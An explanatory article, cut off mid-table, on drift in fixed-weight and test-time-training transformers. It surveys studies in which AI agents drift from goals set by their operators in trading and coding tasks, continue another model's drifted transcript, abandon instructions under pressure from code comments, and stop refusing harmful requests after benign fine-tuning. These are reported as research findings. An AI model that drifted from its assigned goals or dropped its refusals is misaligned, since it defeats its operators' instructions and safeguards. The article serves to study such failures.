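# How far findings about drift in fixed-weight transformers apply to models that update their weights at test time

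## What do drift and test-time weight updates mean?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most are transformers, which stack attention layers, where each token draws on the tokens before it, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. A transformer's weights, the numbers it learns in training, normally stay fixed after release, but its behaviour can still change from one version to the next or over a long conversation. Researchers call this change drift. Some newer models update some of their own weights while they process text, which is called test-time training (TTT). Most research on drift has studied models that don't do this.

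### Parameters and the context window

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large models have billions of them. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. An algorithm measures how far the network's prediction is from the token that came next, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes for a particular input. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) explains that in a standard network, the weights stay fixed after training while the activations vary with the input.

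A conversation enters the model through its context window. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, defines the window as all the text a model can reference when it generates a response, including the response itself. The application sends the whole window again at every turn, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. A correction in the user's third message therefore affects the tenth answer only because that message is still part of the input.

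None of this changes the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, a piece of AI journalism from Transformer, points out that a user's praise during a chat leaves the weights unchanged. Developers adjust them in large batches before deployment. A new conversation starts from the same weights, without the old text. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, likens the result to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which patients keep their old memories and can follow a conversation but cannot form new lasting memories.

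A fixed-weight transformer is one whose parameters do not change while it is in use. Its developer may still fine-tune it (train it further on new data) and release the result as a new version, whose parameters also stay fixed during use.

### Three levels of learning after deployment

Systems built around a fixed-weight model can still adapt to their users. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to follow a system's behaviour over time. Their paper, *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguishes three levels of learning after deployment according to what changes.

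At the first level, in-context learning, information accumulates over the turns of a single session and influences later responses. It disappears when the session ends. The second level is storage-based. The system writes information to an external store and retrieves it later, as memory features in chat applications do. In Anthropic's illustration, a user states a preference on Tuesday, the assistant writes a note, and on Thursday the application inserts that note into a fresh conversation before the user's first message. The model has the same parameters on both days, and only its input differs.

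The third level is parameter-based: the system's parameters change after deployment in response to experience, and the change persists across turns and sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning and new version releases because these require a deliberate act by a user or developer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* uses an imaginary coding assistant to compare current practice with continual learning. Under current practice, the developer trains, freezes, evaluates and deploys the assistant, and people use the frozen version for months. With continual learning, the assistant updates while it serves users, so training and deployment become one process.

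The same formal description applies to all three levels. Let z be the system's internal state after some number of turns and sessions, including any stored notes, earlier text and current weights. Given an input x, the system samples its output from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system "frozen" if z always keeps its starting value, so that the same input always gives the same output distribution. A fixed-weight transformer in a chat application is not frozen in this sense, because z includes the conversation so far.

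An experimenter can tell the levels apart by resetting them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, recommends clearing the context, deleting stored records or restoring earlier weights to find out where an improvement persists. The same procedure works for an unwanted change.

On their project page, Pacchiardi and colleagues list test-time training (TTT) under the third level. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) similarly distinguishes in-context learning, which leaves parameters fixed, from TTT, which updates some of them during inference (when a trained model processes input and produces output). The third level correctly describes what TTT changes, but it is a less certain match for how long the change lasts, because several TTT language models discard their updates at the end of each document.

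### Fast weights, slow weights and resets

Fast weights are parameters that change during inference, while slow weights are set during training and stay fixed during inference. The review *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces the idea to work by Christoph von der Malsburg in 1981. It describes a system of two networks in which a slow network generates changes to the weights of a fast one. The fast weights can change at every time step as new observations arrive, while the slow weights typically stay fixed after training.

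*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how a network can store text in its weights. It starts with a transformer whose attention layers have all been removed. This network sees only the current token when it predicts the next one, so it has no memory of earlier tokens. The network then trains as it reads. Given the first token, it predicts the second, compares its prediction with the actual token, and takes one gradient step. The updated MLPs now carry some information about the first token, which can affect the prediction of the third. If a document keeps following "Port" with "Selwyn", these steps make "Selwyn" a more likely continuation of "Port", even when the network can no longer see the earlier sentences.

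These updates during inference form the inner loop. The outer loop is the earlier training that prepares the model for them, and it strongly affects how well they work. In the experiment by Tandon and colleagues, applying inner-loop updates to ordinarily trained weights gave results barely better than the memoryless network's. When the outer loop had optimised the starting weights for the loss *after* such updates, the same network performed almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

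Usually only a small part of the model changes at test time. The full version of the design by Tandon and colleagues updates MLPs in the last quarter of its layers. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates one matrix inside existing MLP blocks and freezes each block's other two. Titans, a Google architecture, instead adds a learned memory module, a small network that stores information from its input by changing its own parameters. All of these are research models of modest size. Tandon and colleagues tested models with up to 3 billion parameters, and Feng and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion.

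A reset returns the fast weights to their starting values after a sequence or session. Feng and colleagues reset at document boundaries so that content from one document cannot leak into the next. The alternative is to carry the updated weights forward. Both options date back at least to *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019). Its standard method starts from the trained parameters for every test sample, whereas its online method starts from the parameters as updated on the previous sample. *TTAPS* (2022), a paper on adapting image models, also distinguishes adapting to each sample individually from adapting online without resets.

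This choice matters a great deal for drift. With a reset, the changes a document makes to the weights last only until that document ends, so the update belongs to the third level by location and to the first by duration. Without a reset, the model processes the five-hundredth document with weights shaped by the previous 499, and nothing in the arrangement itself stops a change from building up. An operator could in principle skip the reset in a model designed to have one. But the outer loop in Tandon and colleagues' design optimises for sequences that all begin from the same starting weights, so the model would then be running under conditions its training did not cover.

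### Drift, value drift and representation drift

Drift is a change in a model's behaviour or internal representations relative to an earlier reference point, such as a previous version, the start of a conversation or the state of the fast weights before the model processes a document. A model that answers arithmetic questions less accurately after an update has drifted, though not in its values. Pacchiardi and colleagues make a related distinction between capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do).

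Value drift is drift in the goals, priorities or norms that a model's behaviour expresses. If a model takes a supportive stance in 30 per cent of its answers to questions about immigration, and in 50 per cent after further training, its expressed stance has moved by 20 percentage points. *Value Drifts* (2025) measures value drift this way, by comparing the probability of each stance on a topic at the start and end of a training phase. The definition covers only expressed values, so it applies whether or not a model holds values in any deeper sense.

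Whether a model appears to have drifted can depend on which points in the conversation are compared. *Model vs. User* (2026) examines conversations in which the assistant's instructions steer towards one value and the user pushes towards another. When those values were self-direction and security, the assistant's steering prevailed on average over the conversation in all three models tested. However, two of the three expressed the steered value early and then moved strongly away from it between the first and last turns.

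Representation drift is a change in a model's activations on the same fixed input. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, feeds identical texts to a model before and after an update and computes

r = ‖K′ − K‖ / ‖K‖,

where K holds the activations before the update, K′ those after it, and the bars denote overall size. Take an activation of just two numbers, (3, 4), which has length 5. If an update turns it into (3, 5), the change has length 1 and the drift is 20 per cent.

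Such drift need not show in behaviour. In Wu's experiment a language model learned seven tasks in turn while only a table of stored vectors, its N-gram memory, could change. Its activations on general mathematics and code texts moved by 26 and 15 per cent, yet it lost none of the code problems it had solved before and predicted the mathematics texts about as well. The geometry explains how this can happen. If the output layer stays fixed, the lead of one candidate token over another changes by exactly

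(u₁ − u₂) · e,

where u₁ and u₂ are the output weights for the two tokens and e is the change in the final activation. Only the part of e that lies along u₁ − u₂ counts. In the two-number example, if the choice between the tokens depends on the first number alone, a move from (3, 4) to (3, 5) has no effect on it.

Neuroscientists call a similar pattern representational drift. According to *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025), individual neurons gradually change their responses to constant inputs while behaviour does not noticeably change. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) also studies drift in artificial networks. In image classifiers that learned a sequence of tasks, later processing stages changed faster than early ones, while the coarse organisation of classes stayed recognisable.

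A model's disposition can also change without the change showing in its answers in one mode of use. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share of harmful advice. Internal readings moved steadily as that share rose. When the model reasoned before responding, its answers showed no such steady movement up to a share of three-quarters. With reasoning switched off, the same parameters produced answers that did shift steadily, so the absence of drift in the answers depended partly on how Kaplan tested the model.

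The reverse case occurs in ordinary conversations. A fixed-weight transformer may express different priorities at turn 40 than at turn 1 because the text in its window has changed. It has no representation drift in the strict sense, because given the identical text again, it would compute the same activations, apart from small numerical differences. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a statement a model internally represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end. This change also comes from different input. In a TTT model, activations can change because of the input or the weights. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can let the model process a long document, remove the document from the window, keep the fast weights, and present the original test text again.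 Any difference in activations must then come from the weights.

### When a finding transfers

A finding about fixed-weight transformers applies to a model that updates its weights at test time if the mechanism behind the finding also operates in that model. Two models can both process long conversations but retain them in different ways, so a surface resemblance between them is not enough to show that the finding applies.

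Goal drift illustrates the rule. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of language-model agents, defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. It attributes part of the effect to pattern-matching, which grows stronger as the context fills up. A transformer with full attention can imitate any earlier action in its context. In the main design by Tandon and colleagues, attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens, so direct imitation of anything older should weaken. But that model also takes gradient steps on its own output once it has generated enough to fill a batch of about 1,000 tokens, and those steps could reinforce patterns that attention can no longer reach. This is an inference from the architecture, which does not show which effect is larger.

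Applying findings about skills to values requires a separate inference. Tandon and colleagues and Feng and colleagues mainly measure how well their models predict text and retrieve details from long documents. An update that damages a model's recall of a fact may or may not damage its habit of refusing dangerous requests.

The mechanisms in these designs that bear most directly on drift are memorisation, forgetting and the confinement of updates to one module. Test-time updates store the content of the input in parameters, and a stored item might affect only answers about that item or might shift behaviour more widely. Forgetting happens through deliberate decay, resets and interference, in which storing one item damages the recall of another held in the same parameters. It can erase drift that earlier text caused, but it can also erode what the model learned in training. Because of that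 risk, Tandon and colleagues keep a second, unchanging MLP beside each one they update. Freezing the rest of the network limits where weights can change, but the frozen layers downstream still receive the updated module's altered output. In Wu's model, activations in later layers drifted even though no weight outside the memory table changed.

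## What has been found about drift in fixed-weight transformers?

Researchers have mostly studied drift during a long task separately from drift caused by fine-tuning between versions, using different models and measures for each. The evidence also suggests that the two kinds of drift have different mechanisms.

### Goal drift over a long task

*Technical Report* tests goal drift in a simulated stock market, where an agent manages a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. The agent's system prompt (the developer's instructions, placed before the conversation) assigns it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each simulated quarter, the agent receives new prices and uses software tools to buy and sell stocks. Every stock serves either the assigned goal or a competing one, such as profit, so the researchers could infer the agent's working goal from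 its trades without relying on what it said about itself.

The researchers tried to move the agent off its goal in two ways. The first was pressure from news articles and stakeholders' emails, which argued for the competing goal for 30 quarters but never directly told the agent to change. The second was a temporary goal, given in a system prompt that told the agent to pursue profit until it met a set target and then return to cutting emissions. They scored the ten quarters after that point.

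The main score compares each test run with a baseline run that has no pressure and no temporary goal:

D = φ(baseline) − φ(test),

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal. If the share is 80 per cent in the baseline run and 60 per cent in the test run, the drift score is 0.2. The maximum is 1, and movement towards the assigned goal counts as zero. A second score covers inaction, where the agent fails to sell shares it bought for the temporary goal.

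The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents under pressure had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 if their assigned goal was profit, and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agent to completely ignore the competing objective significantly reduced drift in every case.

Returning to the original goal after a temporary one was harder, even with the stronger wording. Drift rose with the length of the temporary phase, though by very different amounts across models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. In 240 runs, some with a temporary phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks and only occasionally kept a few old shares.

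A longer temporary phase puts more text between the agent and its instructions, and it also adds more examples of the agent pursuing the other goal. To test the effect of distance alone, the researchers replaced the whole phase with one user message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than with the original phase and rose only slightly with length. Haiku's inaction score was the only exception.

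A test for imitation kept the user messages but replaced all the agent's earlier replies and tool calls with a sentence of random strings. An agent that copied this sentence could not use its tools and would get the maximum drift score. Scores rose as copies of the sentence accumulated, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to copy it most.

The evidence for imitation as an explanation of drift is weaker than the evidence against distance. Most of those correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive. Copying a nonsense sentence is also quite different from copying an investment policy. A more realistic test swapped transcripts between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a transcript by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Sonnet continued a transcript by GPT-4o mini, it bought stocks that served the wrong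 goal, which it had never done after its own transcripts. Most individual differences in this test were also not statistically significant.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes separate evidence against a simple effect of length. In Vending-Bench, agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model had runs in which it got stuck in loops and rarely recovered, but these collapses showed no clear relation to how full the context window was. They were failures of competence, which do not necessarily involve a change of goal.

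In-context imitation, in which a model repeats its earlier behavior, is the explanation that best fits the trading results. An agent that faced only pressure and started by buying the right stocks could keep to its goal by repeating its earlier actions, but an agent that had been given a temporary goal had to depart from them. The finding therefore depends on earlier actions remaining available to the model in some form. It also concerns only goals set by a prompt, because the researchers did not test goals or values that a model acquires in training.

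### Drift from another agent's transcript

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with models released in 2025: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the Gemini and Claude models both with reasoning, where a model works through a problem in writing before it acts, and without it. They used GPT-4o mini for comparison.

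Their score describes the portfolio at a single moment t:

D(t) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / B,

where S is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that serve the competing one, and B is the total budget. An agent with 80 per cent of its budget in the right stocks and 20 per cent in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Because the score is not cumulative, an agent that corrects itself can return to zero.

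Over 30 quarters of pressure, all the newer models showed little or no drift. Each newer model then took over a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted over 30 quarters, and continued it for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. With reasoning switched on, Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

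A temporary goal made recovery even harder. GPT-4o mini worked through a 32-quarter temporary phase and ten further quarters before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 reliably reached a score of zero within the next ten quarters. Most other models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt told the agent to use its whole budget. But an agent that buys correctly and neglects to sell has a different problem from one that has adopted the temporary goal. Unclear instructions may also explain some of the remaining drift, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly said that the budget included existing holdings.

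A model's own transcript can also cause drift. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Claude with reasoning also adapted well.

Deference to the system prompt was a poor guide overall to a model's resistance to drift. Menon and colleagues tested whether resistant models simply give the system prompt more authority than later text by adding a user message that contradicted the assigned goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini obeyed the system prompt in every run, which fits that explanation. But Qwen3-235B obeyed it next most often, although it readily continued other agents' drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, even though they had switched goals reliably when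 the system prompt changed.

The size of the effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, models were assigned to rank insured patients first but were pressured to favour the most severely ill. When newer models took over a drifted transcript after a period of pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio. The exact sizes are uncertain because the emergency room setting had only five simulations per condition, and the trading takeover under pressure used a single GPT-4o mini transcript.

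Inherited drift depends on the model treating a record of past behaviour as a guide to what comes next, whoever produced that record.

### The pull of values learned in training

Text in a context window acts on a model that already has tendencies from training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents instructions that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. Each run had 12 programming tasks, with code comments in favour of the opposite value. The researchers then swapped the values in the instructions and comments to see whether the agents drifted equally in both directions.

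The agents often stopped following their instructions when they met comments in favour of a competing value. They mostly kept to an instruction that put security first, but when the instruction put efficiency first, GPT-5 mini violated it in none of its runs at the start and in all ten by the ninth task. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also abandoned an instruction to preserve raw user data after seeing comments in favour of privacy, although they had followed it almost perfectly without those comments. Grok Code Fast 1 moved the other way, from privacy towards usefulness of the data.

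These results fit the idea that agents drift more easily towards values that training has made strong. An agent that starts by favouring speed and ends by favouring security now acts on a different priority, but that priority was probably already in its weights. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that the causal evidence is limited. They tested three pairs of values, and some violations that occurred without pressure may have been simple mistakes.

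A model can shift within a context even without deliberate argument. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that both conversation and reading changed models' stated beliefs. In tasks where each choice of tool implied a belief, the models' choices changed in line with their statements.

This kind of drift depends on the accumulated text activating dispositions stored in the slow weights. It could occur in another architecture if training leaves similar dispositions in its slow weights and the text can still activate them.

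### Value change during post-training

After training a model on large amounts of general text, developers usually train it in two further stages, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, with one labelled as better.

*Value Drifts* tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through both stages. The researchers chose 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each at every saved checkpoint. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with 92 per cent of the classifications.

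SFT changed stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Most of that change came in the first 9 per cent of training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed neutrality but raised support by 15 points. These shifts matched the slants of the datasets. About 72 per cent of the sampled WildChat items were neutral, and 67 per cent of the Alpaca items were supportive. Both datasets are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them political opinions.

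Preference optimisation on two standard datasets usually changed these stances little, but on climate change one method raised support by 27 points and another by 20, both more than Alpaca had added on immigration. A plausible reason for the usually small changes is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differed in style, tone or length and took much the same stance, so training on them did little to shift the model's stance.

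The researchers tested this explanation with 9,453 prompts, each paired with one supportive and one opposing answer. This time the training method made a large difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the answer pairs, raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were marked as preferred. When the opposing answers were marked as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. A variant called SimPO, which trains towards a fixed gap in probability between the two answers, raised support by 15 points. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) left support almost unchanged, but it produced larger value changes when the researchers weakened its penalty for departing from the model's starting behaviour.

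Evidence from much larger models is consistent with the main finding. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* tested versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received only SFT after pre-training. They behaved much like the production versions in tests of unsafe answers, excessive refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The paper does not extend this claim to other model families, and it tested safety behaviour, whereas *Value Drifts* measured stances on public questions.

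Training a model on a text makes it more likely to give similar answers and to express any stance the text contains. A strong change requires a training objective that lets the model move away from its earlier behaviour, and data that either has a consistent slant or clearly contrasts preferred and rejected values.

### Alignment change after training on mathematics and code

Training data with no obvious slant can also change how a model behaves. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming. They then measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, acceptance of correction, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the evidence).

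One study compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model writes its own solutions, a program checks them, and training makes successful solutions more likely. The average absolute change in alignment scores was 4.96 percentage points after SFT and 1.53 after RLVR. In an equivalence test with a five-point margin, 18 of 60 combinations of model and measure counted as shifted after SFT, compared with three after RLVR.

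Individual changes after SFT varied widely around the average, from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 18, and improvements were about as common as losses. Safety, factual accuracy and controllability were often among the most affected. Some changes kept growing during training. In one model trained on mathematics, the score for following instructions had fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint and by 11.8 at the end. Sycophancy sometimes changed early in training and then partly recovered.

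Elcock and colleagues also looked inside the models. For seven concepts, such as refusal and power-seeking, they collected activations on contrasting inputs and measured the distance between the average activations for each side. They then calculated

ratio = distance after training / distance before training.

A ratio below 1 means training has made the two sides harder to tell apart inside the model. SFT reduced the distance between them for several concepts, while RLVR mostly preserved it. Across models and checkpoints, changes in the ratio correlated with changes in behaviour, with strengths from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. Wu's experiment with an N-gram memory had shown large activation changes with little loss of skill. The two results are compatible because Wu measured overall movement, while Elcock and colleagues measured specific directions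 related to alignment. Internal change can also outlast a change in behaviour. The models' activations moved steadily further from their starting point even when some behavioural scores recovered.

Much of the difference between training methods seems to depend on how far they move the model's output probabilities. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(z) ln[P(z) / Q(z)],

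where P gives the probability of each output z after training and Q gives it before. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.9 before training and 0.5 afterwards, and complies the rest of the time. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. With no change it would be zero.

Drift declined when Elcock and colleagues added a penalty on this divergence to SFT in two models, with the average change falling from 4.68 points without a penalty to 2.29 with the strongest one. The penalty limits good and bad changes alike, so it also removed some improvements. Their RLVR runs also stayed close to the starting model, but those runs used a KL penalty too, so comparing them with SFT does not show how much training on the model's own answers contributed.

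*RL's Razor* (2025) comes closer to isolating that contribution. It compared four training methods on science questions. Methods that trained on the model's own current answers matched the others' performance with a smaller KL divergence, whether or not they also learned from failed answers. The divergence on the new task also predicted how much earlier knowledge the model forgot.

Why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT remains a theoretical puzzle. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on a few successful answers, while SFT tends to spread it across all the answers in the data, so one might expect reinforcement learning to forget more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) examines the question with simple distributions built from bell curves. When the starting distribution had one peak, SFT could forget less. When it had several, which is arguably closer to a language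 model, reinforcement learning preserved the existing peaks better.

Both of those papers are about forgetting, not values. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) has a more direct link to values. After models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, their safety and helpfulness scores fell as the KL divergence from their starting behaviour grew, with smaller drops in larger models.

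Training produces these effects by moving the model away from its starting output distribution. How far it moves depends on the source of the training text, the strength of any penalty, and the number and size of the updates. Findings about SFT would therefore be most relevant to systems that learn from text people have written, and findings about RLVR to systems that learn from their own successful answers.

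### Loss of refusals after benign fine-tuning

Refusal of harmful requests can be far more fragile than the averages in the 15-dimension study suggest. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary, harmless instructions. They tested each model as released and after additional safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests answered unsafely and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after fine-tuning on 100 random examples from Alpaca.

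| Model and extra safety training | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama, 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama, about 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 256 examples | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen, about 10,000 examples | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

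The training took only 25 gradient steps (five passes through 100 examples in batches of 20). In Qwen, refusals largely disappeared while general knowledge fell by only three to five points. The effect on Llama was less selective, because its MMLU scores also dropped by 14 to 16 points. After training on 5,000 examples, Llama had lost much more than its safety training. Its MMLU score was about 28 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

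An existing explanation is that models lose safety because of a few training examples whose gradients oppose those that support safety. Guo and colleagues found that this conflict affected how much safety a model lost, but that a model could lose safety without it.

They propose that the models still represent a request as harmful but no longer reliably connect that representation to a refusal. To examine this, they converted each layer's activations into provisional predictions of the next word. After fine-tuning, words associated with refusal still became more likely in the middle and later layers, but words associated with compliance rose sooner and ended up more likely. A small amount of renewed safety training quickly restored refusals, which also suggests that the representation of harm had survived.

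The researchers locate the change in the last MLP layers. They measured sharpness, which is how strongly the probability of a target answer changes when the weights shift slightly in the most sensitive direction. After fine-tuning, the sharpness of the final MLP output matrix rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for a science quiz.

They also copied the final layer's activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 per cent of the difference between refusal and compliance. The output layer takes those activations as its input, so replacing them should restore most of the original answer wherever the change began. The sharpness measurements and the layer-by-layer predictions are therefore better evidence of the change's location.

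Restricting the update with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains small added matrices, delayed the loss of safety. In the released Llama model, LoRA training on 100 examples left unsafe answers at 2.4 per cent, but training on 5,000 raised them to 44.8 per cent. For Qwen, the figures were 4.5 and 9.1 per cent.

On this account, the loss depends on updates that alter how the late layers get from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. Those updates may change the late layers directly, as full fine-tuning does. It is unclear from this account whether changing the input from earlier layers would have the same effect.

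### A geometric explanation

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask why training on an unrelated task should affect safety at all. Earlier work suggests that safety depends on relatively few directions in the space of possible weight changes. If an update pointed in a random direction, the expected share of its squared length lying in d sensitive directions, out of n in total, would be d/n. With 100 sensitive directions and a billion parameters, that share is one ten-millionth, so unrelated training should almost always leave safety nearly unchanged.

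However, real updates are not random, and the gradient changes as the weights move. Springer and colleagues argue that training can begin in a harmless direction and then curve into a sensitive one.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows how. Suppose safety depends only on y, and fine-tuning minimises the loss

L = −x − cxy,

where c is a small positive number. Both weights start at zero. The first gradient step changes only x, so it has no effect on safety. Once x is above zero, though, increasing y also reduces the loss. After a short training time t, x is approximately t and y is approximately ct²/2. If the loss of safety grows with the square of y, it grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time then multiplies the loss of safety by 16.

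For a full model, the loss of an aligned behaviour after a small weight change Δθ is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to weight changes in each direction. If g is the initial fine-tuning gradient and H describes how that gradient changes from place to place, the weight change after time t is approximately

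Δθ = −tg + (t²/2)Hg.

The term −tg may have no component in the sensitive directions, but (t²/2)Hg can still have one, which corresponds to y in the two-weight example. This component grows with t², so squaring it again gives a loss that grows with t⁴.

The proof requires that safety depends strongly on a small set of directions, that the initial gradient has almost no component along them, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes later updates towards them. The loss of alignment that Springer and colleagues describe as inevitable is so only if all three conditions hold. They did not measure the curvature condition in a language model because the calculation required too much compute. The result also covers only early training, close to the starting weights. Their main derivation assumes that the starting model is already optimal for the aligned behaviour, although they state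 that weaker assumptions suffice.

Their experiments support parts of the argument. In Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, sensitivity to weight changes was concentrated in a few directions. The researchers also calculated how much each completed fine-tuning update overlapped with those directions. For full fine-tuning, this score separated datasets that made the models more harmful from those that did not, with one exception. It did not work well for LoRA. The score measures only where the weights ended up, so it does not test whether they followed a curved path or whether the damage grew with t⁴.

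The behavioural results also varied by model. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.42, but LLaMA's only from 1.11 to 1.38. After LoRA fine-tuning on the same problems, LLaMA scored 1.10, so fine-tuning on benign data did not make every model more harmful.

In both accounts of lost refusals, safety depends on a small number of sensitive directions, but the accounts differ on how sensitive the aligned model is before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues assume that it is already sharply sensitive in those directions. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made their model roughly a hundred times less sensitive in most layers, and that high sensitivity returned in the last layers only after benign fine-tuning. Both could be partly right, since a few directions can dominate even when overall sensitivity is low.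 A direct test would need to track the sensitive directions and how the weights move throughout training.

The geometric mechanism depends on gradient steps that accumulate in the same weights. A single step from the aligned model follows only the initial gradient. Curvature begins to matter when each new step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

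## How do these architectures change their weights while running?

Test-time training repeatedly updates the same weights by gradient descent, much as fine-tuning does. A TTT layer processes a 32,000-token text in about 2,000 small batches, each updating the weights left by the previous one. TTT-E2E (end-to-end), the main design by Tandon and colleagues, uses about 32 larger batches for the same text. But these updates change only part of the model, and most designs discard them when the text ends. The designs also differ in the loss they minimize, which determines what the weights store.

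### TTT layers

An ordinary attention layer computes and stores a key and a value for every token in its window. The key works like an address, and the value holds the content. For a later token, the layer computes a query and returns an average of the stored values, weighted towards those whose keys best match the query. The number of stored keys and values grows with the text, so each new token takes more computation than the one before.

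Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced this record with a small model f of fixed size. The weights W of the small model are the layer's hidden state, meaning the information that the layer carries from one token to the next. For each token x_t, three matrices produce a key θ_K x_t, a value θ_V x_t and a query θ_Q x_t. The layer measures how badly the small model recalls the value from the key,

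ℓ(W; x_t) = ‖f(θ_K x_t; W) − θ_V x_t‖²,

and takes a gradient step to reduce that error:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient and η is the step size. To produce its output, the layer applies the updated model to the query:

z_t = f(θ_Q x_t; W_t).

Only W changes at test time. The outer loop trains the three matrices on ordinary next-token prediction, which shapes what the inner loop stores. The outer loop also trains a rule that sets the step size for each token, and it can train the starting weights W₀. Every new sequence begins from the same W₀, so nothing carries over from one sequence to the next.

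A memory M consisting of a single row of two numbers shows what a write does. M starts at (0, 0). Multiplying it by a key k gives the recalled value Mk, and the loss is ½(Mk − v)². With a step size of 0.5, each write changes M by

−0.5 × (Mk − v) × k.

The table follows three writes. The first two store the same item, and the third stores a different one.

| Write | Key k | Value v | Recall before the write | M after the write |
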